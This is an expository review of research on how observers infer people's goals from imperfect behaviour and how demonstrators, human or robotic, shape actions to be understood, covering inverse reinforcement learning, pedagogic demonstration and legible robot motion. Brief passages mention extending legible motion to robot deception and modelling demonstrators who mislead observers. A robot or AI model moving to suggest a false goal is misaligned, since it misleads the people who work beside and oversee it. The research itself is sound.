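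Direct replications would be valuable, because some well-known findings about toddlers have not held up. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated an experiment on whether two-year-olds anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. Two of the original researchers took part, and the team found no evidence of anticipation in 160 children. That experiment used a different task and tested a more demanding ability, so the result doesn't refute Meltzoff's, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on a study of forty toddlers.

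Newer evidence suggests that infants also consider what could go wrong. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months an animated character jumping over trenches to reach its goals. The jumps were identical and never failed, but some trenches were deeper than others. The infants inferred which goal the character preferred from how deep a trench it would risk jumping to reach each one, and this result held in a preregistered replication. An observer who considers possible failures can thus learn more from a success, and a failed jump still shows that the jumper expected to make it.

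### Good execution of a bad plan

A person can carry out a plan perfectly and still fail because the plan was bad. An observer who attributes every error to noisy choice has trouble explaining such failures. Suppose this observer sees someone walk to the shop without their wallet, and treats each pointless step as a separate mistake with a probability of 27%, the chance of choosing an option that is one unit worse. Ten such steps in a row have a probability of about two in a million, so almost any other explanation looks better, such as that the person wanted a stroll. If the observer instead treats the trip as the result of one oversight, with a probability of perhaps 5%, the ten steps follow from it and need no further explanation.

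Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an observer along these lines, which assumes that people plan only a limited distance ahead. The simulated agent searches possible next moves up to a limit that varies at random, then carries out the most promising partial plan. It plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what it sees. Because the observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, it doesn't have to work out the best route to every goal in advance.

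They tested it in a maze with three gems, where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one journey, the agent spends its first key to get closer to the blue gem without realizing that it needs the two other keys first, and it can no longer reach the gem. Some earlier plan recognition methods assume that the agent can always achieve its goal, so they cannot identify the blue gem as the likely goal after this failure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer identifies it as the likely goal when the agent unlocks the first door on the way to it.

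In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points in ten journeys, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. The new model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one journey, the agent first seemed to be after the yellow gem and then turned back for a second key. People changed their judgment to the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow gem as more likely. Because it allowed enough random noise to account for mistakes, it also interpreted turning back as a random step.

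The new observer was less clearly ahead at identifying the true goal. Halfway through the journeys in this maze, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, against 60% for the best version of Bayesian IRL. Three quarters of the way through, it was still at 74% and Bayesian IRL had reached 80%. But that version had the complete paths in advance, which a real observer would not have, and without them Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing.

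The model's account of planning is surely wrong in detail, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. On journeys by five real people, it identified the right gem 79% of the time at the three-quarter mark. It did worse, at 53%, on simulated agents that stopped planning much sooner than it assumed. These tests were considerably simpler than working out what someone wants from their life, because the observer chose from a list of three to 20 goals and nothing in the environment happened by chance.

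### Acting sensibly in an imaginary world

A plan can also fail because the planner misunderstands how the world works. Baker and colleagues' food-truck model allows for false beliefs about where things are, whereas a driver on ice has a false belief about what their actions do.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer people's beliefs about how the world works, even when those beliefs are wrong. The method assumes that people act almost optimally given their beliefs. People first perform tasks whose goals the machine already knows, and the machine looks for the physics they would have to believe in for their actions to make sense. It then uses that physics to interpret people's actions when it does not know their goal.

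The first stage needs several tasks with different targets. If every task had the same target, any action would fit the assumption that the person thinks every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues also limit the imaginary physics to outcomes that some real action could produce, as if the person had pressed one button while meaning to press another.

In a simulated navigation task, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from users who misunderstood the physics, because it assumed that they knew what their actions would do. It learned accurate rewards when it used the users' imagined physics from the first stage. A method that inferred the rewards and the imagined physics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

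Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. By the machine's estimate, their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. The machine then estimated where players expected each action to take the craft and replaced it with the action that would get the craft there in the real game. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

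This shows that crashes can be useful demonstrations if the machine knows the player was trying to land, but it is weaker evidence about what players believed. A player who understands the game but reacts slowly might also do better in a slower version, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The distinction may not matter much for helping someone land. The human experiment tested assistance, and the researchers tested the learning of unknown rewards only in simulation.

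### Indifference or inattention

A demonstrator may know what they want but fail to show it because they can't attend to everything. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it. If it assumes the person doesn't care, it will carry coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop.

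They extend the usual Boltzmann-rational model by giving each feature of the task its own measure of attention:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here τ is the path of the arm and φ_i(τ) measures a feature of it, such as closeness to the laptop. The weight θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how reliably they attend to it. These two affect the probability of a path only through their product. An observer therefore can't distinguish someone who cares strongly about a feature but gives it half their attention from someone who cares half as much and gives it their full attention. If β_i is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about θ_i.

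Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot ask the person for clarification. Features that the person is controlling should vary little from one demonstration to the next, so the robot looks for features that vary more than that. A language model helps narrow these down to the ones people are likely to care about. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain about, say, the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with people and a real robot arm, the robot recovered the intended rewards significantly better with these targeted requests than with random questions or further unguided demonstrations.

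One weakness is that asking the question may influence the answer. Someone who has just heard a robot mention the laptop may leave more space around it than they would normally want. Still, a slightly overcautious robot is better than one that spills coffee on the laptop because nobody told it not to.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Each method above makes some assumption about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

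p(R) = π

The observer wants to infer the person's reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer already knows the person's policy, π, perfectly and would learn nothing from watching longer. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because for any R, some planner would produce π from it. One such planner produces π regardless of what the person wants.

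Take a walker who always keeps to the pavement. All of these explanations predict the same behaviour:

| What the walker wants | How the walker plans |
|---|---|
| To keep off the grass | Well |
| To walk on the grass | By always choosing the worst option |
| To do whatever they are doing at each moment | By taking the best immediate option |
| Nothing | By always taking the pavement |

If the second explanation is true, a helpful robot should lead the walker onto the grass. If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, it has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible result.

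Preferring simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, usually works against such problems, but here it is not enough to rule out the lower three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes both a planner and a reward function can also generate the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. "The walker wants nothing and always does this" is about as short as that minimum, because it contains little besides the behaviour.

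The second explanation puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner. The two signs cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. They add only a few characters to the program, so the second explanation is nearly as simple as the first. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether people want something or its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the silly ones. It would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the influence is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a reasonable programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the true explanation could be a single character. But the argument about minus signs assumes very little about the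 language, and it is enough to show that Occam's razor fails even without the conjecture.

### What shared assumptions can settle

People nonetheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to people too, so people must share what the two researchers call *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. This implies that a machine with the right assumptions could make these judgments too.

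Weak assumptions are enough to rule out the strangest explanations. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can dismiss the explanation that a walker who always avoids the grass wants to walk on it. Merker and colleagues' formula includes a similar assumption. Attention cannot fall below zero, so a person can neglect the laptop but cannot reliably do the opposite of what they want.

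Shared assumptions help less in deciding how much of an ordinary choice is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If someone keeps trying to give up smoking and keeps buying cigarettes, a machine designed to help has to decide whether trying to quit or buying cigarettes is the mistake, and people who know the smoker well might not agree.

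### Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour

Reddy and colleagues' first stage suggests a way to rely less on assumptions. The machine can learn how people plan when it knows their goal, then use that knowledge when the goal is unknown. This narrows the possible interpretations of their actions, but only if participants adopt the goal the experimenter gives them and plan the same way when pursuing their own goals. Someone who plans carefully in a video game may still manage money badly.

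Observers can also ask people what they want, which is often the best option in everyday life. But what people say is also behaviour, so the same argument applies. An answer helps only if the observer assumes that the speaker is fairly honest and knows what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions. Even so, the assumption that people usually mean roughly what they say is easier to accept than most theories of how people plan.

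An observer might also look at how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are excellent, but Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show which explanation is right, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.

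Her action does not provide this evidence, but to interpret the evidence, an observer must know what the parts of the program stand for. In the example, the variables have helpful names such as "board". A brain has no such labels, so the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

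## Acting to be understood: how demonstrators change what they do

The observers described so far interpret whatever the demonstrator happens to do. A demonstrator who wants to be understood can make their intention easier to infer by choosing actions that few other intentions would explain.

Suppose the walker in the park knows that walking on the grass is allowed and wants a watching friend to know it too. The walker can predict that stepping on the grass would make a literal observer certain that it is allowed, while walking on the pavement would lower the observer's belief from 1/2 to 1/3. The grass is therefore the better choice, even though it doesn't get the walker home any sooner.

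Ho and colleagues call this belief-directed planning. Like the parent tying a shoe, the demonstrator weighs an action's practical result against what a literal observer would conclude from it. The demonstrator must therefore imagine the observer's calculation, including which intentions the observer is considering and how likely each would be to produce the action.

The parent plans as if the child didn't know this was a lesson because the reasoning needs a starting point, and a child who reads the actions literally provides one. The parent could then plan for a child who does know, the child could allow for that, and so on without end. Ho and colleagues add that most of the benefit of models of this kind comes from the first few layers of this reasoning.

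### Choosing the clearest demonstration

Ho and colleagues began their 2016 paper on showing with an existing theory of how people teach by example. If you teach someone the idea of even numbers by drawing three at random, with repeats allowed, you are as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees only twos will probably think you mean "the number 2". The second set is a better lesson because it rules out more alternatives.

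Applied to demonstrations, the rule is

P_show(D | R) ∝ P_lit(R | D)^α

Here R is the true reward function, D is a demonstration, and P_lit(R | D) is the probability a literal observer assigns to R after seeing D. The exponent α sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers informative demonstrations. When α is 0, every demonstration is equally likely. At 1, the probability of choosing a demonstration is proportional to P_lit(R | D), and at very high values the demonstrator always picks the most informative one.

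If the grass is allowed, the friend assigns probability 1 to the truth after seeing the walker cross it, and 1/3 after seeing the walker take the other route. When α is one, the walker therefore chooses between the routes in the ratio 3 to 1, taking the grass 3/4 of the time instead of half. When α is two, the ratio is 9 to 1. If the grass is forbidden, the walker never steps on it, because doing so would convince the friend that it is allowed. The table shows this pedagogic walker's choices when α is one.

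| | Walker takes the grass | Walker takes the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Grass forbidden | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the same as for a walker who ignores the friend. With only two routes, the walker's best way to convey a ban is to use the pavement, which leaves the friend 2/3 sure that there is one. In a real park, the walker could convey the ban more clearly by going up to the lawn and then deliberately walking around it.

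The friend benefits from the teaching even without noticing it and while interpreting every step literally. When the grass is allowed, the friend's belief in the truth after one crossing averages 2/3 if the walker ignores the friend and 5/6 if the walker is pedagogic.

One demonstration can be clearer than another even if both end in the same place. Ho and colleagues prove this for a tiny grid with two goals, X and Y, where an inner and an outer route both reach X in two steps. Someone heading for Y might stray onto either route, but more likely the inner one. The outer route is therefore better evidence that someone is heading for X, and a demonstrator who is trying to show the goal takes it more often.

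The preference can be slight, because the observer can already infer a lot from the arrival at X. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outer route leaves a literal observer 89% sure of X and the inner route 80%. If α is 1, a demonstrator choosing between the two takes the outer route only 53% of the time. Raising that to 89% requires an α of about 20.

### Weighing the message against the task

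The 2016 formula has no separate term for how well a demonstration gets the task done. A long detour scores as well as a direct route if both leave the observer with the same belief. To keep the options manageable, Ho and colleagues considered only demonstrations that were below a maximum length and that someone simply doing the task might plausibly produce.

In the full paper of 2021, Ho and colleagues put the practical result and the message into one sum. The demonstrator gives each action a value:

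Q(a, s, b) = E[ r + k(b′(w) − b(w)) + γ max Q(a′, s′, b′) ]

The first term, r, is the ordinary reward for the step. The second is a bonus for any gain in correct belief. Here b(w) and b′(w) are the probabilities that the literal observer gives to the true state of the world before and after the step, and k is how much the demonstrator cares about that gain. The last term is the value of the best next step, which γ discounts slightly because it comes later. E is the average over possible outcomes. The demonstrator then chooses an action by the usual exponential rule, with a small chance of picking one at random. If k is zero, the demonstrator is just doing the task.

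Suppose the route over the grass is now a little longer, making it worth one unit less to the walker than the pavement. A walker who ignores the friend takes the grass 27% of the time when it is allowed. A literal observer knows this, so a walk on the pavement lowers the observer's belief that the grass is allowed, but only to 0.42, while a step on the grass still raises that belief to 1. Informing the friend is worth the extra distance if k is above about 1.7. When k is 5, the walker takes the grass 87% of the time.

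Because the bonus is for a *change* in belief, the best action depends on what the observer already believes. Once the walker has stepped on the grass, the friend is certain and the walker can go back to the shorter route. Similarly, a parent who sees that the child has understood the awkward loop can finish the bow at normal speed. The demonstrator also gains nothing by confusing the observer and then clearing up the confusion, since the later gain only cancels the earlier loss.

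The same formula can describe people who want to hide their intentions if it rewards the demonstrator for lowering the observer's belief in the true intention.

### What people do when asked to show

To see whether people behave like this, Ho and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In each, one group just did a task. A second group also had to show something to a partner who would see their moves, and expected a bonus that depended on how well the partner did.

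In the first experiment, 59 usable participants had to reach one of three possible goals on a grid. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was at the lower right. Moving right and then up to the upper goal took the same number of steps as moving up and then right. Moving right first looks like heading for the lower goal, so the model predicts that people who are showing will tend to go up first.

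Across the two goals for which the model predicted a difference, people who were showing the task took the more telling path on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing it. The preference was clear but far from universal. For the goal at the lower right, the model predicted no difference, yet people who were showing swerved more on the way there. Ho and colleagues suggest that they swerved to signal a direct approach to the goal.

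There is little to teach when the task is to reach a single goal, because the partner sees where the route ends. In the second experiment, the teaching task was to convey a rule that the partner would need on a different grid. A yellow tile ended the round and was worth ten points, and white tiles were worth nothing. Each of the other colours (orange, purple and blue) was either safe (zero points) or dangerous (minus two points), which made eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants included in the analysis first learned and applied each of the eight. The experimenters then told everyone which colours were safe in each round, and asked half of the participants to show this to a partner.

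People doing the task went efficiently to the yellow tile. People showing it took detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. They also spread their visits more evenly across the colours and revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. The published standard errors and test statistic for the revisit comparison don't agree with each other, but the difference is significant by either.

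These detours make sense as messages. Going straight to the goal over white tiles reveals nothing about orange tiles, and crossing one orange tile may be a mistake. But someone who keeps returning to orange tiles when they could easily avoid them almost certainly knows that they are safe.

The detours took the demonstrators extra time but did not affect their scores, since a step on a safe tile neither earned nor lost points. Participants who were showing the task ended up with about as many points as those who were only doing it. The experiment therefore shows that people will add a message when it doesn't lower their score, but not how they weigh communicating against doing the task well when the two conflict.

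### An unsuspecting machine learns more from showing

Ho and colleagues then ran maximum-likelihood IRL on both sets of demonstrations. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing, both when people gave the demonstrations and when the models simulated them.

The algorithm did not assume that people were teaching. Like the friend in the park, it benefited because the demonstrations contained more steps that would have been unlikely if the tiles were dangerous. A designer could therefore improve what a machine learns just by asking people to show it the task. Milli and Dragan later used these data to examine what happens when the machine does assume that people are teaching.

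The researchers made the algorithm's task easier by ruling out positive rewards for every tile except the goal. Without that restriction, an algorithm that sees someone repeatedly circling over blue tiles might infer that blue tiles are worth collecting. A literal observer is bound to misread some messages, and the restriction prevented one of the more obvious misreadings.

### Deliberate detours or random wandering

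Someone who wanders the grid at random will also visit more colours and retrace more steps. In the 2021 paper, Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting the model to each person's moves, with and without the bonus for correct beliefs. A model with extra adjustable numbers always fits at least as well, so they used a statistical test of whether the improvement was larger than chance would produce.

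Adding a bonus for the observer's beliefs did not significantly improve the model's fit for the 29 people in Experiment 1a who were only doing the task (p = 0.15), but it did for the 29 who were showing (p < 10⁻³⁹). Random wandering can't explain this improvement, because the model without the bonus could already adjust how random people's actions were to fit the data. The average fitted weight on the observer's beliefs was 5.3 for those showing and 2.6 for those doing.

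Experiment 1a appears to be a more thorough analysis of the same 58 people as the 2016 result, not a replication, because the task and the numbers of people recruited and excluded are the same.

Experiment 2a, with 80 new participants, was more demanding because showing could lose players points. Players earned 50 points for reaching a yellow goal on a grid, but lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player two tiles forward instead of one, which made it possible to jump over a red tile. The jumpers worked three times in four in some rounds (strong) and one time in four in others (weak). All players knew which kind they had, and 41 of them also had to show it to a partner, winning or losing 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

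A player can show that jumpers are strong by jumping several times in a safe place, where the partner can count how often the jumper works. Jumping toward a red tile is no better as evidence, since a jumper works equally often everywhere. If the partner only counted results, the player would have no reason to take the risk.

An observer who also considers intentions can learn more from a risky jump. With strong jumpers, a player who tries to leap over a red tile loses 2.5 points on average, because the player lands on it one time in four. With weak jumpers, the average loss is 7.5 points. If walking around would take five extra steps, a sensible player jumps only when the jumpers are strong. The observer can therefore infer what the player expects from the attempt, even if the jump fails. Observers learn from failed attempts by the same inference, but here the demonstrator relies on them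 to make it.

Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators who planned for each kind of observer. Both kinds of demonstrator jumped more than a player who was only doing the task, but only those planning for an observer who reads intentions took more risky jumps. Human demonstrators behaved like this second kind. Those who were showing made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those only doing the task, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is the paper's best evidence that people count on observers to read their intentions, and aren't simply displaying more of the facts.

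The modeling results were less clear this time. Adding the bonus for beliefs greatly improved the fit for people who were showing, but it also improved the fit for people who were doing, by a much smaller but still significant amount. This doesn't necessarily mean that the people doing were trying to inform anyone, since a more flexible model can fit habits that the simpler one misses. In the fitted model, 18% of the moves by people showing were treated as random, compared with 3% for people doing, so the theory evidently does not yet explain a fair amount of what people do when showing.

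### How far the experiments reach

The grids were small and the participants were paid online workers. The experimenters told one group to show something and promised to pay them according to their partner's success. The results establish that people can plan for an observer's beliefs when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted. Other evidence for the spontaneous behaviour includes a 2002 study, cited by Ho and colleagues, of "motionese", the way mothers modify their actions when demonstrating objects to infants.

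The demonstrators had another advantage that real teachers lack. They had practised working out the rules themselves, so they knew exactly which possible rules the partner would be choosing between, eight in one experiment and two in the other. A parent showing a child how to tie a shoe doesn't know everything the child might conclude. If the child is wondering about something the parent hasn't thought of, such as whether the lace has to go around the thumb, an exaggerated loop may emphasize the wrong thing.

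### Robots that make their goals clear

Roboticists studied the same mechanism with a robot as the demonstrator and a person as the observer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) called motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. They argued that the most predictable motion can be quite different from the most legible one.

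*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), a longer account of this work, compares legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what anyone who knows them would predict.

A robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring objects can move directly towards it or first bend away from the other object. The direct path is predictable, but for much of the way it could lead to either object. The bent path is longer, but it lets an observer tell sooner which object the arm is reaching for.

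The robot works out what the observer will think by a form of inverse planning. The observer expects efficient motion, so a goal becomes less probable the more the path so far looks like a detour on the way to it:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

S is the starting point and Q is where the hand is now. C is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal G from Q and from S.

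Suppose two cups stand 6 cm apart, each 10 cm from the robot's hand, and each centimetre of movement takes one unit of effort. If the hand moves 2 cm straight toward the right-hand cup, it is then 8 cm from that cup and 8.4 cm from the left-hand one, and the observer is 61% sure that it is going for the right-hand cup. If the hand instead moves 2 cm at 45 degrees to the right, it is 8.3 cm from the right-hand cup and 9.2 cm from the left-hand one, and the observer is 72% sure. This clearer movement makes the whole path to the right-hand cup about 3 mm longer.

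The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, giving more weight to early moments:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and f(t) is a weight that shrinks over time, so the score is higher when the observer infers the goal early. This is the main difference from Ho and colleagues' 2016 formula, which depends only on what the observer believes after seeing the whole demonstration. Timing matters because a person working beside the robot needs to know which cup it is reaching for before it gets there. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses this score.

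The robot starts with the predictable path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. The resulting movements are exaggerated, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. Animators have long used exaggeration to make movements easier to read.

### When exaggeration stops helping

Dragan and Srinivasa compared legible and predictable movements in an online study of 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and faster correct answers earned higher scores. They averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small.

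Other viewers rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The predictable movements matched better overall, except with the robot HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The robot's calculation relies on the observer's idea of efficient motion, and people may not share one for an unfamiliar machine.

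The score can also reward absurd movements. With two goals, bending the path further away from the wrong one always raises the calculated probability of the right one, however extreme the path becomes. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the path's cost and tested seven caps with 297 people. Legibility improved as they raised the cap from its minimum to 40, then stopped improving.

A follow-up with 90 people showed that too much exaggeration can make the goal less clear. Halfway through the movement, viewers were more confident about the goal with a cap of 40 than with a cap of 320. With the higher cap, they were more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object, a possibility its calculations had left out. Human demonstrators who exaggerate too much also risk leaving observers unsure what they are doing.

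### Tests with people who have to respond

Later studies tested robot motion with people who had to act on what they saw, rather than just watch a video. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and increased their trust and comfort. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), people in a 2015 collaboration study by Dragan and others significantly preferred legible motion to merely predictable motion. Dragan's thesis also extends the method to deception, where the robot moves in a way that suggests the wrong goal.

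Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use the method to show a person the robot's guess about what they want. Someone with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers the target and helps. If a tissue and a cup lie in much the same direction, the user can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly and has to keep steering. The robot therefore chooses movements by adding two scores, one for progress toward the inferred target and one for how well the movement distinguishes that target from the most easily confused alternative. The sum has the same form as the formula in Ho and colleagues (2021). In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's guesses better and put in less effort than with ordinary assistance.

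Legible motion helps only if it conveys something the observer is trying to work out. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide corridor while a robot repeatedly came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One signalled its destination, as in the earlier work on reaching, three signalled which side they would pass on, and one did not signal.

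The table shows how early the two settled on paths that would leave a comfortable gap, measured as the time before they were closest to each other. It also gives people's ratings of the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot signalled | Gap settled in advance (seconds) | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the one that was emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, choosing the one the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 5.66 |
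| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination was no better than not signalling. People in a corridor can already see that an approaching robot is going to the other end. They need to know which way to step, and the path that makes the destination clearest doesn't show them, because it runs straight down the middle.

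The two highest-rated robots also adapted to the person, so some of their advantage may have come from getting out of the way. The robot that picked a side at random tests signalling more cleanly. It settled the gap almost a second earlier than the silent robot, though people rated it no more competent. Goyal and colleagues added the timing measure only after people's own reports of how quickly they could tell where the robot was heading showed no significant differences.

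In a second study, another 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive robots still settled the gap about 1 to 1.5 seconds earlier than the silent one, but the distracted walkers rated all three about the same.

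## The pragmatic observer: reading an action as a message

In the park, a walker who knows that walking on the grass is allowed and wants to teach this crosses the grass three-quarters of the time instead of half the time. A friend who realizes this can learn more from seeing the walker cross the grass than one who interprets every step literally.

Suppose this friend sees the walker take the pavement. A teaching walker does that a quarter of the time if the grass is allowed, and always if it is forbidden. Multiplying each figure by the prior of 1/2 gives 1/8 and 1/2, which rescale to probabilities of 1/5 that the grass is allowed and 4/5 that it is forbidden. A literal observer would still give a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, and would need to see a second pavement crossing to reach 1/5.

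### The update rule

Ho and colleagues write the pragmatic observer's calculation as

b′(W, G_I, G_B | D, O_L) ∝ P(D | W, O_L, G_I, G_B) × b(W, G_I, G_B)

This is Bayes' rule again, with b, b′ and D defined as they were for the literal observer. The literal observer calculates the probability of the demonstration as if the person were only doing the task, while the pragmatic observer calculates it as if the person had chosen the demonstration partly for its effect on someone watching. In the park example, this changes only the probability that a permitted walker stays on the pavement, which falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

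The extra symbols stand for things the observer now has to keep in mind.

| Symbol | What it represents | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| W | How the world works | Where each route leads |
| G_I | The demonstrator's practical goal | Getting across without a penalty, if there is one |
| G_B | The demonstrator's communicative goal | Wanting the friend to know the rule |
| O_L | The literal observer the demonstrator has in mind | A friend who starts at 1/2 and takes every step at face value |

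The communicative goal matters because an action can mean the opposite if the demonstrator wants to mislead. A walker who wants the friend to get the rule wrong, and doesn't mind trespassing, would always take the pavement if the grass were allowed. If it were forbidden, this walker would walk on the grass three times out of four. An observer who knew this would treat a pavement crossing as evidence that the grass is allowed, and their belief that it is allowed would rise to 4/5.

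A demonstrator stops signalling once they think the message has been understood. To follow a demonstration with several steps, the pragmatic observer therefore has to track two sets of beliefs, their own and those of the imagined literal observer, which the demonstrator is trying to change. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this in a version of the rule that updates after every action.

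A second crossing shows how it works. After one walk on the pavement, the pragmatic friend's own belief is 1/5, but the walker is planning for an imagined friend whose belief is 1/3. Another walk on the pavement would lower the imagined friend's belief to 1/5, while a step on the grass would make them certain that it is allowed. If the walker chooses by the same rule as before, a permitted walker takes the grass five times as often as the pavement, and so takes the pavement again with a probability of only 1/6. If the pragmatic friend sees a second pavement crossing, their belief therefore drops from 1/5 to 1/25. A literal observer who saw the same two crossings would have a belief of 1/5.

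Ho and colleagues simplify the observer's task in their experiments. Their simulated pragmatic observer already knows that the demonstrator wants to inform truthfully and which literal observer the demonstrator has in mind, so it only has to infer the state of the world, such as which colours of tile are safe. It still has to work out how a teacher would act in each possible world, and each of those plans has to cover the imagined observer's beliefs as well as positions on the grid. Ho and colleagues could solve these planning problems only approximately, by replacing the continuous range of possible beliefs with a limited set of points.

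### The route not taken

Both observers see the same pavement crossing. The pragmatic observer infers more from it by considering that the walker could have used the grass but didn't.

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, describe an abstract case with the same structure, in which one piece of data fits two hypotheses and another fits only one of them. If teacher and learner reason independently, the teacher has no reliable way to convey the hypothesis that fits only the ambiguous data. A ban on walking on the grass is such a hypothesis, because a walker can express it only by using the pavement, which people allowed on the grass also use. But if teacher and learner take each other into account, a teacher who wants to show that walking on the grass is allowed will walk on it to avoid confusing the learner. The learner can then interpret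 walking on the pavement as a sign of a ban. Listeners reason the same way when they hear "some" and infer "not all".

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be put in terms of a machine that costs one, two or three coins. The teacher can say that one coin is enough, that two are, or that three are, and picks the true lesson that gives a literal learner the best chance of getting the price right. A literal learner who hears "two are enough" can't tell whether the price is one or two, and "three are enough" rules out nothing. Averaged over the three prices, this learner gives the true price a probability of 61%. A pragmatic learner gets it right every time. If the price were one coin, the teacher would have said so, so "two are enough" must mean that the price is two. By the same reasoning, "three are enough" must mean that it is three.

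This kind of inference depends on the alternative having been available and on the demonstrator having thought about the choice. If the lawn is under water, nobody walks on it whatever the rule is, so a pavement crossing leaves both observers at 1/2. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, list both assumptions in their account of how people interpret speakers, and note that in principle the account also covers communicative actions without words.

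### Amplified evidence and explained detours

Ho and colleagues identify two effects of reading an action pragmatically. In one, which they call *inferential amplification*, the observer draws the same conclusion as a literal observer, but more firmly, because someone who knows the answer chose to present this evidence. The drop to 1/5 instead of 1/3 is an example.

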